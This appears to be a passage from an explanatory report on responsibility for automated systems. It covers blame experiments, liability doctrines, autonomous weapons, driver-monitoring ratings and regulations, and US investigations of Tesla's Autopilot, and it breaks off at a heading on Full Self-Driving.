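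Beckers and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on cars with two drivers, either of which could be a human or a machine. One drove and the other monitored. When only one made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both failed to save a pedestrian, participants blamed the human more. They rated a machine that drove at 68 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility if another machine was monitoring it, but 57 if a human was. In these first experiments, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

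In a later survey, 2,000 Americans read realistic news articles about such crashes, and the difference was under 3 points. People therefore seem to blame the human more, but perhaps only slightly.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when each drove alone. A machine may get less blame in a shared car because people can blame the human instead. But *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people assigned some responsibility even to occupants who had no direct control, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

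Blame can also fall on the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Where participants had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the user or victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but the results do show that the blame people would give an AI does not automatically pass to the company behind it.

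Operators' views of their own responsibility don't match their control exactly either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, participants had one, two, four or six actions available. Those with one option felt less responsible for crashes than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

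In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, but participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with only one. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes, since they gave their ratings only at the end. If not, a designer could make operators feel responsible by offering them choices that make no difference.

### What a captain owes

People also have duties before anything goes wrong, and these can cover matters they do not directly control. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts Hart's story of a ship's captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost the ship, and he blamed the loss on exceptional winter storms.

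The captain's duty applied in storms as well as in good weather, although no captain controls the weather. It also covered the work of the helmsman and the lookout, whom he could direct but not fully control. The duty seems to break the rule, because he was responsible in advance for some things that were beyond his ability.

One solution is to say that a duty to secure an outcome is only a duty to take the steps one can take. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so "keep the passengers safe" must mean maintaining the ship, checking the weather, posting a lookout and staying sober. A captain who does all this and still loses the ship in a freak storm has done his duty.

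This explains why the sober captain deserves no blame, but it leaves out part of his duty. Nobody can list all the necessary steps in advance. Managers at the nuclear plant that demanded verbatim compliance tried to, but their workers faced situations the procedures did not cover. Someone responsible for an outcome also has to look for steps that nobody has listed. If a driver's only duty were to watch the road with her hands on the wheel, she could fulfil it while her car ran into a cyclist.

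The duty also continues after the usual steps have failed. Even a blameless captain has to launch the lifeboats, call for help and explain to the families what happened. He cannot end the duty by delegating it, because after posting a lookout he still has to make sure the lookout stays awake.

A duty can concern an outcome that its holder does not fully control, but it can require only steps that the holder can take. If a carmaker writes that the driver is responsible at all times, the driver still has no useful guidance for the last half-second before a collision, when there is nothing left to do.

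*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each action. In its example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Her duty is to give the agent rules, specify when it must ask her, and review its work to improve the rules. If the agent still causes harm, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability.

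### Responsibility without fault

Others also accept forms of responsibility that do not depend on fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider cars so highly automated that their users cannot usefully intervene. They argue that it can still be fair to make users pay for accidents, because users choose to expose other people to a risk. But they reject making each user personally responsible for her own car's crashes, because a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from the others and is unlucky. They would instead share the cost among all users through a tax or compulsory insurance.

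Suppose a million users have 100 serious crashes a year, each costing 500,000 euros. If the users share the cost, each pays 50 euros a year. If users instead had to pay for their own crashes, a scheme that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject, 100 people would owe 500,000 euros each and the rest would owe nothing. Sharing is fairer to users, but it gives the carmaker little reason to improve the software unless the carmaker also pays something. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit manufacturers' liability, but not abolish it, to encourage them to develop safer cars.

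The law already makes some people pay for harm that was not their fault. Under strict liability, a person must compensate others for certain harms even if she was careful. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for harm caused by another, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake at work. The employer chooses to run the business, profits from it and can buy insurance, though it does not consent to each mistake. Nguyen and colleagues note that legal scholars have considered treating harm by AI similarly.

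A defendant's liability can also exceed her share of the fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim with a $100,000 injury is 1% at fault, one defendant is 1% at fault, and another is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant who was 1% at fault. The rule protects the victim if the other defendant has no money, but it does not imply that the defendant who pays caused more of the harm.

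Autonomous weapons raise the question of whether someone can agree in advance to be responsible. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that military robots could be independent enough for people to deny responsibility for what the robots do, yet too unlike people for it to make sense to blame the robots. Other philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create one.

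In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) suggest filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing would agree to be responsible for whatever the robots did, even if she had no other connection with their actions. Champagne and Tonkens see this as an exchange in which she gains the prestige of an office and gives up some of her freedom.

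Her agreement could make it fair to remove her from office after a disaster, but a criminal conviction would still be a kind of defamation, because agreeing would not mean she had done something wrong. The arrangement also helps the armed forces more than civilians, because it makes using the weapons easier to justify. Letting the officer refuse to deploy a weapon she did not trust would protect civilians, but then she would have some control after all. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers a different kind of advance agreement, in which people authorize a system's future actions by setting terms.

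Command responsibility carries harsher penalties. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, describe it as a commander's criminal liability for subordinates' foreseeable violations of the law of armed conflict, even without evidence that the commander shared their guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible only if she had effective control over the forces, knew or in the circumstances should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures within her power. The court would punish her for her own failure to act rather than for her subordinates' actions, so under this version her responsibility does not exceed her control.

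It is less clear how to apply the doctrine to machines. Jenks and Roff argue that it will have to change, while the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* discusses a US principle under which commanders are held to the same standards whether or not AI was involved. Himmelreich argues that commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm they do. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares a machine's mistake to a soldier's honest mistake, for which nobody is criminally responsible either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that people should not accept either accountability gap as inevitable.

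In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), David Enoch argues that people can also take responsibility after the event. By an act of will, they can make themselves responsible for things they were not responsible for before, such as their children's actions or the unforeseen effects of their own, and he holds that they sometimes have a moral duty to do so. Enoch starts from Bernard Williams's work on agent-regret, the special regret that people feel about harm they have caused, even blamelessly. Mason writes in *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (2023) that Enoch's view is broader than those of Raz and Susan Wolf, who discuss only what people do inadvertently.

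Trystan Goetze's *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes between accepting fault, taking on obligations and fulfilling them. A parent who is not to blame for what a child did may still have to do something about it. How much someone must do depends on how closely the events are connected with her identity and agency. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* extends the discussion to autonomous systems, whose designers work in large teams and are far removed from what the systems eventually do. A designer might therefore owe victims help or an explanation without being personally to blame for the harm.

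A blameless driver could take responsibility by visiting the injured cyclist and telling investigators everything she remembers. She controls whether she does these things, so it may be fair to criticize her if she refuses. If she apologizes, it would be unfair for the carmaker to treat the apology as an admission of fault.

These forms of responsibility differ in whose consent they need, whom they benefit and which sanctions fit them:

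| Form | Whose consent | Who benefits | Fitting sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of automated driving | Users, by choosing to use the cars | Victims, and users who would otherwise face huge bills | A tax or insurance premium |
| Strict or vicarious liability | Nobody's for each case, though the defendant usually chose the activity | Victims | Compensation |
| Blank-check responsibility | The officeholder's, freely and in advance | The armed forces, and the officeholder through prestige | Loss of office |
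| Command responsibility | None beyond taking command | Civilians and others whom the laws of war protect | Criminal punishment for failing to act |
| Taking responsibility afterwards | The person's own, though she may have a duty to give it | Victims and their families | Moral criticism if she refuses |

### Where the limit holds

For blame and criminal punishment, responsibility should not exceed ability, if ability includes the person's earlier opportunities as well as those at the last moment. Nagel's view doesn't conflict with this, because luck increases a person's blame only if she was already at fault. Raz's view may conflict with it when a skilled person has an unavoidable lapse. People also disagree about how much blame a small fault deserves when it leads to a death, and about whether someone should break a rule to prevent harm.

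The limit does not apply to causal responsibility, which is a fact about what happened rather than a burden that someone assigns. Nagel's careful driver caused the child's death even though he could not have prevented it. A role can make someone responsible for an outcome he cannot control, provided he can take the steps the role requires. Liability to pay can extend even further beyond a person's control, because its purpose may be to compensate a victim rather than to condemn the person who pays.

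Those who would let responsibility exceed control usually propose conditions. Champagne and Tonkens require that the person consent and receive prestige in return, while Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin rely on insurance. But consent means little if the person cannot refuse. A general can turn down a promotion, but a dairy operator may have to accept responsibility for a sensor's errors or lose his job.

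Any extra pay would also have to match the risk. If operators at the Israeli cheese factory had to pay for one ruined container of milk a month, at about 5,040 shekels, together they would need at least that much extra pay each month to break even. The factory might then find it cheaper to buy a better sensor.

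## Matching a driver's duties to the driver's ability

There are two ways to bring a driver's duty back within her ability. A carmaker can help a Level 2 driver stay alert enough to supervise the car, or the car can take over the whole driving task for a while, as at Level 3, so that the driver can stop supervising. The Level 3 option also requires lawmakers to lift any legal duty to supervise, because a carmaker cannot do so.

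### Watching the driver

The older way to check on a driver uses a torque sensor in the steering column. The sensor detects the slight twist from hands resting on the wheel, which is used as a sign that someone is there. A driver who reads messages with one hand on the wheel passes this check, while a relaxed driver watching a straight road may fail it because she hardly moves the wheel.

A weight can fool the sensor too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to the wheel in one test in its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). Some cars have wheels that sense touch instead, but these also detect only hands.

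A camera facing the driver can track her head and eyes, so it can detect when she is reading messages. It fails if something covers the lens, and sunglasses can hide her eyes. A camera that tracks only her head can't detect that she is looking down while facing forward. IIHS therefore tests eye and head monitoring separately. Its test drivers also drape cheesecloth over a baseball cap to hide their faces, and hold a phone-sized foam block to check whether the car detects that their hands are full.

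Neither kind of sensor can detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for Level 2 systems, states that monitoring is "not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

If the car classifies the driver as inattentive, it usually shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and finally slows down. In an IIHS test of Lexus's Teammate system, the driver looked away with both hands full. The car began visual and audible alerts after four seconds and started slowing down after 16.

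### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

To be rated good for driver monitoring, a system must detect where the driver's eyes, head and hands are. For attention reminders, it must give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then add a third kind or start slowing the car within 20. For emergency procedures, it must start slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. In the safety features category, seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure systems should all be in use whenever the automation is on.

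IIHS gives demerits in seven categories. A total of up to 9 demerits is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor. The totals below come from applying these weights to the category ratings. They include three minor categories that the table omits: lane changes, restarting after a stop, and letting the driver steer without switching the system off.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Demerits |
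|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 |
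| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 143 |

The overall rating is a rough guide to how well a car keeps its driver attentive. Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of all 14, but they failed at least three of the six safety feature tests. A poor mark for safety features adds 50 demerits, enough for a poor rating overall. Eight of the 11 systems rated poor would have received that rating for their safety features alone.

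Mercedes, whose system was also rated poor, replied that the tests measure safeguards against misuse rather than how well the system drives (Claims Journal, *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024). Mercedes is right about what the tests measure, but a supervising driver needs those safeguards. Fortune (2024) reports that IIHS was trying to fill a "regulatory void" left by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. NHTSA welcomed the research and promised to review it.

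IIHS expected carmakers to improve quickly, partly through software updates, and planned to test Tesla's revised software. But in January 2026, its ratings page still listed only the original 14 systems.

The tests measure how a car reacts when an IIHS employee deliberately looks down, in daylight on a straight road, but not how often ordinary drivers look away or whether a better-rated system leads to fewer crashes. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

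### UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 has been in force since September 2024. It applies in countries that approve cars under UN rules, including the members of the European Union, but not in the United States. It requires Level 2 cars to monitor both hands and eyes, and sets deadlines for each warning. The distances here are for a car travelling at 130 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away, at most | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
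|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more forcefully | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take back control | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

This is faster than the 35 seconds IIHS allows before a car must slow down, but five seconds is still much too long if a cyclist is close. A 200-millisecond glance at the road can also count as attention. The regulation requires carmakers to have a way to deal with drivers who keep glancing up and down, but lets them choose the method.

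The regulation defines disengagement as the driver's current inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. This is close to what the 2012 group meant by a lack of ability, but the car has to infer it mainly from the driver's hands and eyes.

Other requirements address ability more directly. The driver must be able to control the car's actions, allowing for her reaction time, even if the system fails. A car that swerves too fast for its driver to correct would break this rule, however attentive she was. She must also be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. But the regulation leaves responsibility with the driver throughout, including for manoeuvres the car starts by itself.

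GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes a first series of amendments, which has since allowed cars to start some manoeuvres themselves and to omit requests to hold the wheel. In June 2026, the responsible UN committee adopted a second series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It lets cars start manoeuvres on roads other than highways too, strengthens driver monitoring, and requires manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authorities. Governments normally have six months to object to such amendments, so the second series could not take effect before the end of 2026.

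Some governments had doubts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that in January, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Neither of the two officials who replied provided any. The head of the drafting group said that each series added new uses rather than fixing safety problems, and the chair of the working party said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data would be welcome.

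Norway liked the better monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. Its concern fits the rule, because these changes give the car more control but leave the driver with all the responsibility. The UN adopted separate global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

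### Attention without ability

Even perfect monitoring would not guarantee that the driver could do her job. In a test-track study published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path, and 21 of them hit the obstacle while looking straight at it.

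The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, but concluded that many of the drivers who crashed had still expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A driver monitoring system would have found nothing wrong with them. The study shows that drivers can look at a hazard without being ready to act on it, though people might take a real cyclist more seriously than a bag on a test track.

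Monitoring also cannot restore a skill that has faded or give the driver more time to respond. A carmaker can improve the driver's chances by making the car's limits easier to predict and its mistakes slower to develop, as the UN rule on controllability requires. If that is not enough, the driver's duty needs to be reduced.

### The British user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the driver's duty by changing the driver's legal role. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if the car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it and standing by to intervene. A Level 2 car therefore cannot qualify, however well it drives.

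While an authorized car drives itself, a person in a position to take the controls is its "user-in-charge". She commits no offence through the way the car drives, so the police cannot prosecute her if, for example, it runs a red light. A company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The government can fine the company or suspend the authorization, and the company commits a crime if it hides certain safety information.

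The user-in-charge still has to be fit to drive, so she can't get drunk, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Her immunity does not cover parking offences or unpaid tolls, and she can lose it by tampering with the system. It also ends if the car signals her to take over and the time allowed runs out.

The Act also requires that the driver be able to perceive the request and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if she never responds. A separate law from 2018 covers compensation. The car's insurer pays victims of a crash that happens while the car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

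Most of this is not yet in operation because the Act, which became law in May 2024, needs detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, private motorists in Britain do not yet have the immunity in late 2026. A British driver using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise is still responsible for everything the car does.

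### Germany's Level 3 drivers

Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, even when she isn't steering. She may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car signals her to, or if she realizes, or should realize from obvious circumstances, that the car can no longer be used as intended.

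The second situation makes her duty wider than in Britain, where the immunity lasts until the car has asked her to take over and her time to respond has run out. A German driver who ignores thick smoke across the motorway because the car hasn't said anything could be at fault. Blaming her seems reasonable if she has noticed the smoke, but it is harder to say what should be obvious to someone who is allowed to look away.

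In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable for injuries regardless of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The law doubles the usual limit to 10 million euros when an automated system caused the harm. The driver can escape liability by proving that she was not at fault. The car records when control switched between her and the system and when the system prompted her to take over, which gives a court more reliable evidence than her memory.

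The law is fully in force, but few people can use it. Mercedes began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. In 2024, BMW followed with a system for slow traffic. In early 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because of high costs and modest demand, and focused on its Level 2 system.

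### What carmakers accept

At Level 2, carmakers generally accept no responsibility for the driving beyond their ordinary liability for defective products. Some have offered to accept more responsibility at higher levels of automation. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. Mercedes has said it will take responsibility for Drive Pilot's driving, provided the driver does her part, including taking over when asked. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses caused by its automated parking system in China.

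These promises establish who will pay, but they cannot protect a driver from prosecution. They also leave room for dispute in the most difficult case, when the car signaled the driver to take over and she responded too slowly.

### One journey in two cars

Suppose a driver makes the same trip in Germany twice, first in a Level 2 car and then in a Level 3 car. She drives through town, spends half an hour in slow motorway traffic and then comes to roadworks that neither system can handle. In this table, "answers" refers to fault, not to who compensates the victims first, which will usually be the keeper's insurer.

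| Moment | Car | Who must watch the road | Who may act | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In town | Level 2 | Driver | Driver and car | Driver |
| In town | Level 3, system unavailable | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Motorway | Level 2 | Driver | Driver and car | Driver |
| Motorway | Level 3 | Car, though the driver must react to obvious problems | Driver and car | Carmaker for defects, driver for misuse |
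| Approaching the roadworks | Level 2 | Driver, perhaps with no warning | Driver and car | Driver |
| Approaching the roadworks | Level 3, after a request | Car, while the driver prepares | Driver and car | Carmaker for defects, driver if she delays without excuse |
| She does not respond | Level 2 | Driver | Driver and car, which stops itself | Driver |
| She does not respond | Level 3 | Car | Driver and car, which stops itself | Driver for not taking over, carmaker for a defective stop |
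| After she takes over | Both | Driver | Driver | Driver |

In the Level 2 car, she has to stay vigilant with little to do, so her duty could exceed her ability at any time during the half hour on the motorway. In the Level 3 car, she can read on the way, and the risk is concentrated in the few seconds after the takeover request. At 95 km/h, a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds may be plenty for someone half-watching the traffic, but too little for someone absorbed in a book. In the Aachen simulator studies, people who had been given Tetris to play were much less likely to take over safely.

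### A takeover the driver may be unable to make

Inagaki and Sheridan objected to the definition of Level 3. In the 2016 version of SAE's standard, the automated driving system prompted the driver to take over and then switched off after an appropriate time, whether or not she had responded. This relied on her being ready, and if she wasn't, nobody would be driving. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Special issue on shared and cooperative control*, note that the definition creates risks for manufacturers as well as drivers.

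Inagaki and Sheridan compared ways of designing the request. Let *r* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *v* the probability that she refuses and *n* the probability that she does nothing, with *r* + *v* + *n* = 1. A takeover by the driver has a benefit *a*, a stop by the car has a benefit *b*, and leaving nobody in control has a cost *c*. The expected values are:

car switches off regardless: *ra* − (1 − *r*)*c*

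driver may refuse, and the car then stops itself: *ra* + *vb* − *nc*

car keeps control until she takes over, and otherwise stops itself: *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and *c* is 100, and the driver takes over 90% of the time, refuses 5% and does nothing 5%. The three designs then score −1, 4.4 and 9.8. In this model, the car that keeps control does best whenever an attempted stop is better than having nobody in control.

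The model assumes that drivers respond equally often to all three designs, but a driver who knows that the car will stop by itself might not bother to respond. Even if she took over only half the time, the car that keeps control would score 9, still far better than the car that switches off whether or not she responds.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered having the car brake gently while it waits, to give the driver more time. This improves safety in the car that switches off regardless. In the car that keeps control, it gives the driver more chance to take over, which helps only if she handles the emergency better than the car would and could do harm if she handles it worse.

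They concluded that SAE should either change Level 3 so that the car keeps control when the driver fails to respond, or add a level between 3 and 4. They did not think such a car would belong at Level 4, because the driver would still be expected to respond.

SAE partly met the objection in 2021 by revising its standard to permit the safer design, but not require it. SAE International says the revised standard recognizes "the possibility of some automated fallback at SAE Level 3". For instance, a Level 3 car might be able to pull onto an empty hard shoulder but not stop safely where there is none.

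UN Regulation 157, under which Germany approves Level 3 systems for motorways, goes further by requiring the car to check that the driver is available and to keep driving after it asks her to take over. If she doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. HAVEit's cars had a similar backup. A car that meets the regulation should not simply abandon control, but stopping in a motorway lane can also be dangerous.

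That solves much of the safety problem, but a driver who tried and failed to understand the situation in ten seconds could still be blamed. German law requires her to take over *unverzüglich*, which lawyers usually read as "without culpable delay". On that reading, a driver who stayed alert and responded as fast as she reasonably could has done her duty, even if the car had already begun to stop.

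## What US authorities found about Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla classifies both of its main driving systems as Level 2, so its drivers must supervise the car for the whole trip. Two federal agencies have examined how well this supervision works. The NTSB investigates individual crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

### What the systems do and what Tesla asks of drivers

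Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and handles junctions and traffic lights. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), because Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States, so buyers who wanted automated steering had to pay for FSD.

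The 2016 owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, with full attention and both hands on the wheel. The car did not enforce the road restriction. Drivers could turn Autosteer on wherever the car detected adequate lane markings, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

The car did check for hands, using a torque sensor, but not often:

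| Period | What the car checked | What happened if the driver failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Force on the wheel | Above 45 mph, a first warning after one to five minutes; at lower speeds, none except on some curves |
| From September 2016 | Force on the wheel | Above 45 mph, a first warning after two minutes, or three behind another vehicle; after three rounds of warnings, no Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car |
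| From 2021 | Force on the wheel, plus a cabin camera | Warnings if the camera detected inattention |
| From December 2023 | As before, with extra checks | More prominent warnings, and suspension from Autosteer for repeated failures |
| From 2024, in FSD | Mainly the driver's eyes, if the camera could see them | Warnings, then suspension for repeated failures |

At 74 mph, a car travels about six miles in five minutes. When the NTSB wrote its report, a UN regulation was about to take effect that allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a warning.

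The 2024 change let FSD drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watched the road, which is closer to what supervision requires. But in December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the newest version would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and Tesla still held the driver responsible.

### Three fatal crashes

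In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. His last action was to set the speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic and that the driver had enough time to see the truck. It could not determine why he was inattentive.

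In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into a damaged barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on his phone. He had told relatives that the car had made the same mistake there several times before, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*.

A year later, a Model 3 drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, much as the car in Williston had. The driver, who was killed, had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash.

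| Crash | The driver | Tesla's design | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Inattentive because he relied too much on the automation | Allowed him to disengage for long periods and to ignore the manual | Truck driver failed to give way |
| Mountain View | Probably distracted by a game; relied too much on Autopilot | Steered out of the lane; monitored the driver ineffectively | California agencies left the barrier unrepaired, which made his injuries worse |
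| Delray Beach | Inattentive because he relied too much on the automation | Allowed him to disengage; Tesla did not limit use to suitable roads | Truck driver failed to give way; NHTSA had no method of checking carmakers' safeguards |

The findings for Mountain View come from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, and those for Delray Beach from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The table shows causes rather than shares of blame because the NTSB does not determine fault. US law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

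Before it criticized NHTSA in the Delray Beach findings, the NTSB had asked the agency, after the Williston crash, to develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems operate only in the conditions they were designed for. It had also asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to those conditions and to monitor drivers better. Duffy (2020) reports that Tesla had still not formally responded after 882 days.

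NHTSA had also investigated the Williston crash and calculated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. It closed that case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Seven years later, it treated similar delays by other drivers as evidence that Autopilot's design was inadequate.

### How NHTSA came to find a defect

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit several stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022 and reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault, or Autopilot being off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups: 211 frontal collisions, 145 losses of control on slippery roads, and 111 departures from the road after the driver accidentally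 switched off Autosteer.

In the frontal collisions, 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, for the 109 crashes with enough data:

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

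In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. At 70 mph, a car covers 156 metres in that time. A driver who was already watching the road might react in 1.5 seconds, brake hard and stop within about 117 metres. A driver who needed four seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking would still be travelling at about 52 mph on reaching the obstacle.

In a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks. At an earlier stage of the investigation, NHTSA noted that many drivers had their hands on the wheel (Fortune, 2022). The agency concluded that the warnings did not keep drivers engaged, and that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers because it combined a weak driver-engagement system with automation that was easy to turn on and did much of the driving.

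The accidental overrides have a different explanation. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. This is a control deficit in the 2012 group's sense. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Autosteer's resistance to the driver's steering could also discourage drivers from taking part at all.

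Investigators mostly see the cases in which supervision failed, so they cannot tell from these crashes how often drivers noticed a hazard and braked in time. The crashes show that many drivers were disengaged and that Tesla's checks had not caught this, but they don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

### The recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

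The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks when the driver turned Autosteer on, used it off controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would lose access to Autosteer, as Teslarati reports. The update did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, a restriction the NTSB had been requesting since 2017.

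NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

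By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts only installations and does not show whether the update made drivers more attentive.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

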